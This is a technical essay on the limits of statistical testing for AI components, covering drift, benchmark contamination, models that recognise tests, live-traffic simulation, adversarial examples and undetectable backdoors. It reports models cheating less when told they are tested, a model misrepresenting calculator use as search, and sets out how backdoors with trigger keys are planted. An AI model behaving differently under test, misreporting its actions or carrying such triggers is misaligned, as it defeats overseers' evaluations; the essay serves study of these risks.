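Boniol and colleagues reported that one ACAS Xu network disagreed with its table in about 2 percent of "clear of conflict" states and 43 percent of turn states. Suppose that 10 percent of test states call for a turn, but the aircraft then flies in busier airspace where 50 percent do, with no other change. Turn states are now five times as likely, so $w=5$. The rate of disagreement rises from 6.1 to 22.5 percent, below the bound of $5 \times 6.1 = 30.5$ percent. The rate would have reached the bound only if every disagreement had been in a turn state.

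Finding $w$ is difficult. Engineers can use logs to check that common kinds of input have not become ten times as common, but they can learn little from logs about rare ones. A kind of input with a probability of 1 in a million in testing and 1 in 1,000 in use has a ratio of 1,000, and a sample of 2,995 test inputs will almost certainly not include it. Nobody knows in advance where the failures are, so the component could fail on that kind of input. In practice, engineers choose $w$ by judging the conditions in which the component will run.

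A tester who knew the density ratio $r(x)$ for every input could do better by weighting each test result by $r(x)$, because the weighted average under $D$ equals the plain average under $D'$. Usually, though, $r$ has to be estimated. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that, for a pass-or-fail property, the resulting error is at most the average absolute error in the ratio. An average error of 0.05 could therefore shift the estimate by as much as 5 percentage points, which is fifty times a bound of 0.1 percent. Reweighting also helps little if the tester saw no failures, since every weighted result is still zero.

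If $D$ is continuous and an adversary submits the same failing input every time, no finite $w$ exists, because that input has probability 1 under $D'$ but zero under $D$, and no multiple of zero equals 1. With text, every prompt has some tiny probability of appearing in ordinary traffic, so the ratio is finite but too large to be useful. A bound of 0.1 percent rises to 100 percent once $w$ reaches 1,000, and a long, strange prompt or a planted trigger phrase that nobody types by accident can easily push $w$ past that.

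### New kinds of input

The density-ratio bound also fails when a small share of inputs in use is of a kind that testing never produced. Total variation distance handles this case. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ assign to any one event, and

$$\Pr_{x\sim D'}[x\in F]\;\le\;\varepsilon+\mathrm{TV}(D,D').$$

If 1 percent of inputs in use are entirely new and the rest follow $D$, the distance is 0.01, and a bound of 0.1 percent becomes 1.1 percent. Collecting more clean tests does not reduce the added 1 percent. For large changes in a familiar mix, the distance can give a weaker bound than the ratio. In the airspace example, the distance is 0.4, which gives a bound of 46.1 percent.

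*Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) discusses a bound of the same additive form for trained predictors, with an extra term for cases where the same input has different correct answers in the two settings. That term is zero for a fixed property, but it would matter for a refusal test if the company had changed its policy on what to refuse since the test.

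The additive bound also applies to traffic that contains a few adversaries. If adversaries send 1 in 1,000 requests and the rest follow $D$, a component whose failure rate under $D$ is bounded by 0.1 percent fails on at most 0.2 percent of all requests, though it could fail on every request the adversaries send.

Distributionally robust methods calculate the worst average result over a whole neighbourhood of distributions around $D$. For a pass-or-fail property with a cap of $w$ on the ratio, they give the same bound as before, $w\varepsilon$, because the worst distribution makes every failure $w$ times as likely. They can give a tighter bound for graded scores. Suppose half of a model's responses have a harm score of 0.1 and half have 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average is 0.2, and multiplying it by $w=10$ gives 2, which is off the scale. But a tenfold cap can at worst concentrate all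 use on the most harmful tenth of responses, so the robust bound is 0.3. Further knowledge about the drift can only lower the bound. These methods also work with neighbourhoods defined by other measures of distance, though somebody still has to choose the size of the neighbourhood.

### Tests that have shaped the component

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a component, each of which fails on slightly more than 1 in 1,000 inputs, and on different inputs from the others. Each version has about a 5 percent chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. The chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent, so a developer who reports only the best version will probably report a false bound. If all 20 versions existed before the draw, the developer can correct for this by dividing the allowed error of 5 percent by 20, which only about doubles the number of tests, to 5,989.

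It is much harder to correct for a developer who looks at the results and then changes the component. In the worst case, the developer trains the component on the inputs it failed until it passes them. The component can then pass the whole test set however likely it is to fail in use, because it may have learned only those inputs.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that the damage depends on how much the developer learns from the test data. If all the feedback fits into $k$ bits, the developer can arrive at no more than $2^k$ different components, and dividing the allowed error probability by $2^k$ restores the guarantee. Ten rounds of "pass" or "fail" give ten bits, which raises the number of tests needed from 2,995 to 9,923. If the developer sees the result for every input, $k$ is as large as the number of tests,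 and this argument gives no bound.

Their reusable holdout, Thresholdout, limits the feedback automatically. The developer can study the training data freely but can access the held-out data only through the algorithm. For any score between 0 and 1 that the developer proposes, Thresholdout compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that. Otherwise, it returns an average with calibrated noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that keeps any single data point from having much effect on the output. With $n$ held-out points, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially in $n$, as long as the number of times the developer overfits is at most quadratic in $n$.

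*The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies the quadratic limit as a weakness and proposes a separate holdout for confirming results before publication. For safety claims, the tolerance may be a bigger problem. Thresholdout checks that two averages agree within a tolerance, which would have to be much smaller than 0.1 percentage points to support a bound of 0.1 percent. A developer who can obtain new test inputs can use the zero-failure bound instead, which is simpler.

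Test data can also reach a component unintentionally. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a real bug report, and a model solves it by writing a fix that passes hidden tests. The original fixes are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. For one task, the Google model produced the fix, including the line numbers, from the identification number alone.

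OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that an earlier model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the full set even if the other 362 are all sound. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the set "Flawed" and gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it, but the two effects don't simply cancel. If a task's description leaves out something the tests require, the task is nearly impossible to solve from the description alone, so a correct solution suggests that the model memorized it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning included the software version that had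 introduced the parameter. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the later history of each project so that a model can't look up the human solution during a test, but these measures don't prevent a model from reproducing a solution that was in its training data.

SWE-bench Verified measures ability, but a published list of harmful requests could leak into training data in the same way. A model might then learn to refuse those requests without becoming any safer on other requests.

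### Components that recognize a test

Test inputs nearly always differ from inputs in use in some way that ought not to matter, such as exam-like wording or an unusually tidy set of files. Such a cue makes the same-distribution assumption strictly false, but this does no harm as long as the component behaves the same with and without the cue. If the component responds to the cue, its failures fall on inputs without it. Those inputs are almost absent from testing and make up almost all of use, so the density ratio on them is enormous. A component that fails only on those inputs can pass any number of tests that contain the cue.

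An ACAS Xu network gets few clues that it is being tested, because it receives the same five numbers in a simulator as in the air. The inputs to a language model contain many such clues. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a recent model considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment test.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat. When the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent. The previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously, though the result comes from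 a couple of days' work on one artificial task and peralice calls it very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap when they compared agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed the success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions. So a model that misidentifies a test's purpose can look less safe than it is. A tester can't account for a model recognizing a test just by adding a safety margin, because even the direction of the error depends on the model and the test.

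Developers don't always measure how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's analysis connected the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how those choices changed, which readers would need to know to correct the results.

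### Testing on live traffic

The most direct remedy for drift and recognition is to draw test inputs from actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had an unreleased model write the next response. Another model then graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they repeated the measurement on real traffic.

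Replaying real conversations largely removed the cues that identify a test. When asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent for every group of conventional tests. Some of those conventional tests were private, so keeping a test secret to prevent contamination doesn't stop a model from recognising it as a test.

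The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, 21 times as many. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the live system. Changes in the conversations themselves would have caused an error of at most about 2.5 times. This bound is useful evidence about the size of ordinary drift between releases, but it isn't a value for $w$, because it covers 20 known kinds of misbehaviour and not every possible event.

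They also found that old traffic gave less accurate forecasts than recent traffic. Forecasts from WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT data. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more over a single model's lifetime than from one model to the next, though changes to the instructions around the model may explain part of the variation within a model's lifetime.

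A sample of live traffic can still miss some kinds of use. OpenAI's sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed the use of their data. People may also use a more capable model for new tasks, which won't appear in logs of the old model's conversations. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial testing for such cases. Agents are harder to test because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to imitate the responses of tools, with access to the original code and records. When a model was given pairs of real and simulated runs, it did no better than chance at picking out the real ones.

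### Keeping the bound current

A fresh test set solves the problem of reuse, but only until its results influence the component. For a language model, people must also write or collect the inputs and judge the answers, and a set written by a small group may resemble real use less than the old one did.

The same statistics apply to monitoring for drift as to testing. If a new kind of input makes up more than 0.1 percent of use, a random sample of 2,995 inputs in use has at least a 95 percent chance of including one, but someone still has to notice that it is new. A monitor that tracks average message length, or the distribution of closing speeds between aircraft, can miss a small cluster of unusual inputs. Checking the property itself on a sample of live outputs avoids that problem, but it finds failures only after they have happened.

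Each update creates a new component, to which the old bound doesn't apply. A company that releases a new version every week and tests each one at 95 percent confidence could issue two or three false bounds a year if each version's failure rate is just over the limit. To keep the chance of any false bound in 52 releases to 5 percent, the company needs 6,944 clean tests per release instead of 2,995.

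Small updates can be checked with less work. If the old and new versions give different outputs on at most a fraction $\tau$ of inputs from $D$, the new failure probability is at most the old one plus $\tau$. For an aircraft controller, a tester can easily compare the two advisories without judging which is right. With a language model, the wording changes almost every time, so the tester has to judge the answers again. Changing the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation also calls for a new test, even though the trained network is the same, because the change alters every input.

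## Rare failures that lie close to ordinary inputs

Even a valid, up-to-date bound on the failure probability does not show how far the failures are from the inputs that passed. In the five-input example with the small cube of failures, an adversary could reach a failure from few starting points. A component that takes an image has thousands of inputs, and its failures can be so rare that random tests hardly ever hit them, yet lie a tiny distance from almost every image.

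### A flat boundary

Take an image $x_0$ that a classifier labels correctly, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its $n$ numbers. Suppose that the errors begin at a flat boundary, a distance $d$ from $x_0$, and fill everything beyond it. Only movement at right angles to the boundary matters. The noise in that direction, as in any single direction, is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the chance $\mu$ of crossing the boundary is

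$$\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. For $\mu=1\%$, the boundary is $2.33\sigma$ away for any $n$.

The length of the noise, by contrast, grows with $n$ and is typically about $\sigma\sqrt n$. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small colour photographs with $n=3{,}072$, so typical noise has length $55\sigma$. If 1 percent of random changes of that length cause an error, some change 24 times shorter causes one too. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calculates these lengths for $\sigma=0.1$ as 5.54 for typical noise and 0.23 for the shorter change. In three dimensions, typical noise has a length of only 0.17 and does not reach the boundary. The two lengths differ so much on CIFAR-10 because random noise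 is spread over all 3,072 directions, while an adversary can put the whole change into one.

The argument goes back to *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), which extended an earlier result for linear classifiers. In $n$ dimensions, a random direction of length 1 has a component of only about $1/\sqrt n$ towards the boundary, so an image moved in a random direction has to go roughly $\sqrt n$ times the shortest distance before its label changes. An adversary limited to combinations of $m$ randomly chosen directions needs about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the shortest distance. If $m$ is 1 percent of $n$, the adversary can find an error only about ten times as far away as the nearest one.

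Their theorem also covers curved boundaries, but only if they curve very little. For a single random direction and 3,072 inputs, the theorem requires a radius of curvature at least 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and the $\sqrt n$ rule gave accurate estimates in experiments on deep networks. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same scaling for noise added to every input at once, and also checked it on deep image classifiers.

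Ford and colleagues tested the flat picture more directly. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1 percent of noisy copies were misclassified, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that the PGD attack could find. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs, lay close to the line that the formula predicts. For one photograph of a panda, noise with a typical length of 31 caused 0.1 percent of copies to be classified as "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, it would be 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The distance predicted from one kind of error can therefore be a poor guide to the distance of another.

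### Error sets of any shape

Real error sets are not flat-sided. For noisy inputs, though, a flat boundary is the best case, because it keeps the errors as far away as their probability allows. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a 1975 result by Christer Borell. Let $E$ be any set with probability $\mu<1/2$ under Gaussian noise. Then at least half of all noisy inputs lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of $E$, and exactly half do if $E$ is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The general form gives the share within any distance $r$:

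$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{dist}(x,E)\le r\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+r/\sigma\big).$$

| Error rate in noise | Half of noisy inputs have an error within | 99% have an error within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 4.65σ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09σ | 5.42σ |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.75σ | 7.08σ |
| 1 in 1 billion | 6.00σ | 8.32σ |

Even the largest of these distances is less than a sixth of the length of typical noise in a CIFAR-10 image. Making errors ten million times rarer, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1 billion, multiplies the distance in the middle column by only 2.6.

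The inequality gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, but no lower bound. A thin region of failures could begin right next to $x_0$ and take up so little volume that random noise would almost never land in it. A known error rate under noise therefore guarantees that most noisy copies have an error nearby, but if testing finds no errors, the nearest one could still be at any distance. To infer a minimum distance from error-free tests, the tester has to assume something about the shape of the error set. If its boundary is flat, 2,995 noisy copies without an error would put the nearest error at least $3.09\sigma$ from $x_0$, at 95 percent confidence.

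For all five models that Ford and colleagues tested, the median distance to an error was already close to the largest the inequality allows. They measured it by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and running PGD from each copy. PGD can miss nearer errors, so the true distances may be shorter. A CIFAR-10 model trained against attacks did better than an ordinary one mainly because it made fewer errors in noise, as the inequality requires of any model already near the limit.

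Measuring errors in random noise is therefore a quick way to check a proposed defence. Ford and colleagues tried several published defences for ImageNet that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none reduced the error rate in Gaussian noise. A defence that leaves this error rate unchanged is suspect, but it may still work. One classifier of handwritten digits, trained against attacks, became more robust to small changes without improving in noise, because its error set looks nothing like the flat case.

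### Photographs are not Gaussian

The isoperimetric inequality applies to noisy copies of an image because the tester chose to add Gaussian noise. The claim that most natural images must lie near an error is much stronger, and it depends on how the images themselves are distributed.

Mathematicians call a distribution concentrated if every set with a modest probability, such as 1 percent, lies close to almost all the rest. Let $h(\alpha,r)$ be the smallest probability that the $r$-neighbourhood of a set can have when the set has probability at least $\alpha$. If a classifier errs on a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs, then at least a fraction $h(\alpha,r)$ of inputs lie within $r$ of an error. Earlier papers calculated $h$ for inputs on a sphere and for other idealized distributions, and concluded that every imperfect classifier has errors close to most inputs.

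This need not be true of photographs. Suppose 1 percent of images look unlike the rest, and a classifier gets exactly those wrong. No small change turns an ordinary image into one of these, so small changes can't cause errors on the other 99 percent.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, measured how close real datasets come to permitting such an arrangement. In a sample of images, they looked for a region that holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the images and whose neighbourhood holds as few others as possible. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, they considered regions consisting of everything outside $T$ boxes. They had to limit $T$ because a complicated region can wrap around the sampled images and look isolated by accident. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value of $h$ if the sample size and $T$ grow together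 at suitable rates.

In most of the settings tested on image benchmarks, concentration allowed far more robustness than the best robust classifiers achieved, so it is not the only reason that image classifiers are vulnerable. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) continued this work, replacing boxes with half spaces, which are regions on one side of a flat boundary.

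The objection that real data are not Gaussian therefore succeeds against the theorem that robust image classifiers are impossible, but it is less reassuring about the classifiers people actually train. The measurement shows that an isolated error region exists, and Mahloujifar and colleagues note that finding a classifier with that error region may be much harder, or infeasible.

### Training on noise and training on attacks

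If errors in random noise and nearby errors are so closely linked, training that removes one kind might also remove the other. PRBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests this with 229 models, 7 datasets and 13 training methods. It uses random noise that changes each pixel value by up to 0.03 in the results below, and AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks. These are some of its results for one 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

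| Training method | Correct on unchanged images | Still correct under random noise | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| With uniform random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |
| AT-PR (hybrid) | 86.35% | 99.68% | 44.01% |

The noise column is an average over images that the model classifies correctly without noise, while the other two columns count all test images.

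For the model trained with uniform noise, 94.9 percent of the correctly classified images kept the right label under at least 99 percent of random changes, but AutoAttack found an error for every image. Testing with noise alone would have made the model seem very robust.

The advantage of training against attacks grew with the size of the noise. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.12, the PGD-trained model was right 94.85 percent of the time, compared with 70.48 percent for the model trained on uniform noise and 47.07 percent for the ordinary one. However, the PGD-trained model lost about 11 percentage points of accuracy on unchanged images.

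Treating the decision boundary as flat explains why training against attacks also protects against random noise, but not the reverse. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.017 in any direction. An adversary with the same limit can choose the sign of every change. If all the pixels matter equally, the adversary can move the image up to $0.03\sqrt{3072}=1.66$ towards the boundary, or 96 standard deviations of the noise. Random noise crosses a boundary 10 standard deviations away only about once in $10^{23}$ tries, so training on noise almost never penalizes the model for a boundary that the adversary can easily reach. A model that withstands the attack has a boundary far beyond the distance that random noise will move the image.

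Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to attacks. Their noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.4, more than twenty times that of the uniform noise in the table, which may explain the difference.

Some methods fall between the two kinds of training. One trains on the random changes that do the most damage, and its model scored 33.45 percent against a 20-step PGD attack but zero against stronger attacks. Another, AT-PR, uses attacks to look for the failure surrounded by the largest region where every input fails, then trains on that failure. It did well in every column of the table, but took 160 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for PGD training and 3 for uniform noise. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random noise, because strong training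 against attacks already provides most of the benefit. The table supports this suggestion for this network, at least for users who can accept lower accuracy on unchanged images.

### Two components that no sample can tell apart

All of this concerns classifiers trained by known methods. Running an arbitrary component on random inputs can never establish a worst-case claim about it.

Let $f$ be a component without failures, and let $g$ give the same outputs as $f$ except on a small region $B$, where it fails. If $B$ has probability $\beta$ under the test distribution, then $n$ independent samples all miss $B$ with probability

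$$(1-\beta)^n\;\ge\;1-n\beta.$$

When no sample lands on an input where $f$ and $g$ differ, the tester sees identical outputs and must reach the same verdict on both. So a procedure that declares $f$ free of failures with probability $1-\delta$ also declares $g$ free of failures with probability at least $1-\delta-n\beta$. With a million samples and $\beta=10^{-10}$, a procedure that approves $f$ 95 percent of the time also approves $g$ at least 94.99 percent of the time. Better analysis can't help when the results are identical. The argument doesn't affect the zero-failure bound, which establishes only that the failure probability is small, as it is for $g$.

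Choosing the inputs cleverly does not help much either, as long as the tester can only run the component. If the input space is divided into $N$ cells and the failures all lie in one cell picked at random, the tester gets the same answers as from $f$ until a query lands in that cell, and so chooses the same queries. The chance that at least one of $q$ queries lands in that cell is at most $q/N$.

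For the language model that must refuse certain requests, let $g$ be a model that complies whenever the prompt contains one particular string of 40 characters from an alphabet of 64, so anyone who knows the string can make it comply every time. There are about $10^{72}$ such strings. A tester who sent a trillion prompts, each containing a million different strings, would have only about a 1 in $10^{54}$ chance of including the right one.

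The argument fails if the tester knows something that rules out $g$. For instance, if the component's score changes slowly with its input, a clear failure must have a ball of other failures around it. This helps more with an ACAS Xu network than with an image classifier, because the share of the input space that a ball of fixed radius fills shrinks very quickly as the number of input dimensions grows. The argument also fails if the tester can read the component's weights, since the code of $g$ has to differ from that of $f$ somewhere.

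### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Reading the weights may not help if whoever trained the component wants to hide something. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on its own randomly drawn cases, and the classifier passes. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

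A backdoor in this sense consists of a training procedure that outputs a classifier together with a key, and an activation procedure that uses the key to turn any input into a nearby one that the classifier gives the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most like a fixed power of the classifier's size. In the black-box version of the definition, the detector can only run the classifier. In the white-box version, it can also read the classifier's complete description, including every weight. In both versions, the inputs that activate the backdoor must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, since otherwise an accuracy test would expose them.

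Goldwasser and colleagues gave three constructions, which rest on different assumptions.

The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The malicious trainer adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original classifier and treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the output. To activate the backdoor, the trainer replaces the signature part of an input with a valid signature. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Even with the full code, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original without the secret key. Seeing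 some activated inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The theorem does not guarantee that the checker is hidden, so an expert who reads the code may notice it.

The second construction is also hidden from such an expert. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses one hidden layer of cosines with random Gaussian weights and trains only the final layer. The malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The replacement weights look Gaussian, but along one secret direction their values cluster at regular intervals. Adding the key, a small change related to that direction, shifts every cosine by half a period, which flips the sign of every hidden unit and therefore the final label. Telling the replacement weights from truly Gaussian ones means solving continuous learning with errors (CLWE), a problem at least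 as hard as finding fairly short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The key is the same for every input, so an observer who sees an input before and after the key is added can recover it by subtraction and use the backdoor too.

The third is a similar backdoor that doesn't rely on lattices, for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. Its secret is a direction with few non-zero entries along which the weights vary slightly more than they should. Finding such a direction is the sparse principal component problem. It is presumed hard because the planted clique problem, which is to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph, is presumed hard.

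### Whether the 2026 lattice results weaken the assumptions

In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Cryptographers use both structured lattices, whose special algebraic properties make encryption faster, and generic lattices, which lack that structure (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). The attack applies to module lattices, a structured family. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size $n$, the running time grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$, only slightly faster than a polynomial.

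The CLWE backdoor relies on the hardness of arbitrary lattices, and a fast algorithm for a special family does not make the hardest lattices easier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no improved classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind the unstructured systems. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson no longer considers the structured problems hard for quantum computers, but he describes the generic problems as apparently unbroken.

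*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) comes closer to the assumption. It gives an algorithm for ordinary, unstructured learning with errors, of which CLWE is a continuous variant. For two ranges of the problem's parameters, the algorithm takes time $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$, slightly less than exponential. That is still far more than any polynomial, so it would not break a claim about polynomial-time detectors. But someone planting a real backdoor might have to make the network larger to be safe from such algorithms.

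The signature backdoor is the least vulnerable of the three to a break in any one cryptographic scheme. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a checker for some lattice-based signatures as a network only four layers deep, but the construction works with essentially any signature scheme, so a malicious trainer could use another if one were broken.

### What the theorems leave open

None of these theorems shows that honest training produces backdoors or that any existing model contains one. The white-box constructions cover networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. Developers normally train all the weights of a deep network by gradient descent, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box backdoor would survive that. They prove that the signature backdoor can be made to survive, because anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one extra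 layer and the same outputs, that further gradient descent does not change.

The theorems rule out detectors whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the network. They don't set a minimum running time for checking a particular small network, so an exhaustive check of a network the size of ACAS Xu could still succeed.

Suppose an ideal training algorithm returned only classifiers with no nearby failures, and someone had an undetectable white-box backdoor for it. A sound robustness checker could never certify a backdoored classifier, because every input to it has a failure nearby. If the checker ran in polynomial time and often certified honestly trained classifiers, it could be used to distinguish the two, which contradicts undetectability. Any sound polynomial-time checker would therefore have to refuse to certify nearly all honestly trained classifiers. A complete solver can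 still give the right answer, but not always in polynomial time.

A bank that can't detect a backdoor may still be able to prevent one. It could supply the random numbers for training and demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm. Together, these would stop the Fourier and ReLU constructions. Such proofs take much more computation than the training alone, and they help little if the bank is also paying the company to decide how to train. The bank could also average the classifier's answers over random noise added to the input, which removes any backdoor that relies on input changes much smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows the noise level in advance can design the backdoor to need larger changes.

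## Estimating failures too rare to count directly

OpenAI has passed one billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. Suppose 1.2 billion people each send its model one query a week. If the model fails on one query in a million on average, it will fail about 1,200 times a week. To expect at most one failure a week, OpenAI would need a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1.2 billion. Showing this with the zero-failure bound would take about 3.6 billion tests without a failure. At any scale, a tester needs about three times as many failure-free tests as there will be uses in a given period to bound the expected number of failures in that period at one.

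### Waiting for a failure

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be at most $10^{-9}$. Software that just meets this limit runs for about $10^{10}$ hours on average before it fails. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel until the first failure would take about 114 years.

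Extrapolation doesn't shorten the wait enough to make testing practical. Programs usually improve as engineers fix the bugs that testing finds, and reliability growth models project that trend forward. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent over six successive versions. A straight line through the logarithms of those rates reaches the required level, $2.8\times10^{-15}$ per input, after engineers have removed 23 bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Testing is feasible only for a system that, unlike a popular chatbot, receives few inputs in use and runs quickly in tests. At one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test, the first failure should appear after 1.3 years of testing.

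In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to measure their death rate. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of nonstop driving. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths.

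Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in the first calculation. But those miles came from a ride-hailing service, so most of this evidence arrived after the cars were in use. A bound for the current software would also count only the miles it drove. The record is much more informative about less rare events, such as crashes with a serious injury or worse. Waymo's figures imply about 3 of these crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

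### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling draws test inputs from a different distribution, the proposal, under which failures are more common, and then corrects for having done so. Let $d(x)$ be the density of the real distribution $D$ and $q(x)$ the density of the proposal. Then

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[x\in F]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{d(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x\in F\}\right].$$

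The tester draws from $q$, scores each pass as zero and each failure as $d(x)/q(x)$, and averages the scores. The same reweighting can correct for drift, but here the tester chose $q$ and normally knows both densities. The average is right in expectation as long as $q$ gives some probability to every failure that $D$ can produce.

Take the earlier component with five inputs, whose failures fill a cube of side 0.01. Suppose an engineer suspects a particular box of side 0.02, and the box does contain the cube. A tester who draws only from the box hits a failure once in 32 draws. The box has a volume of $3.2\times10^{-9}$, which is also the weight of each failure, so the estimate is close to

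$$\tfrac{1}{32}\times 3.2\times10^{-9}=10^{-10}.$$

Ten thousand draws give this estimate with a typical error of 6 percent. Plain sampling would take about ten billion draws to find one failure.

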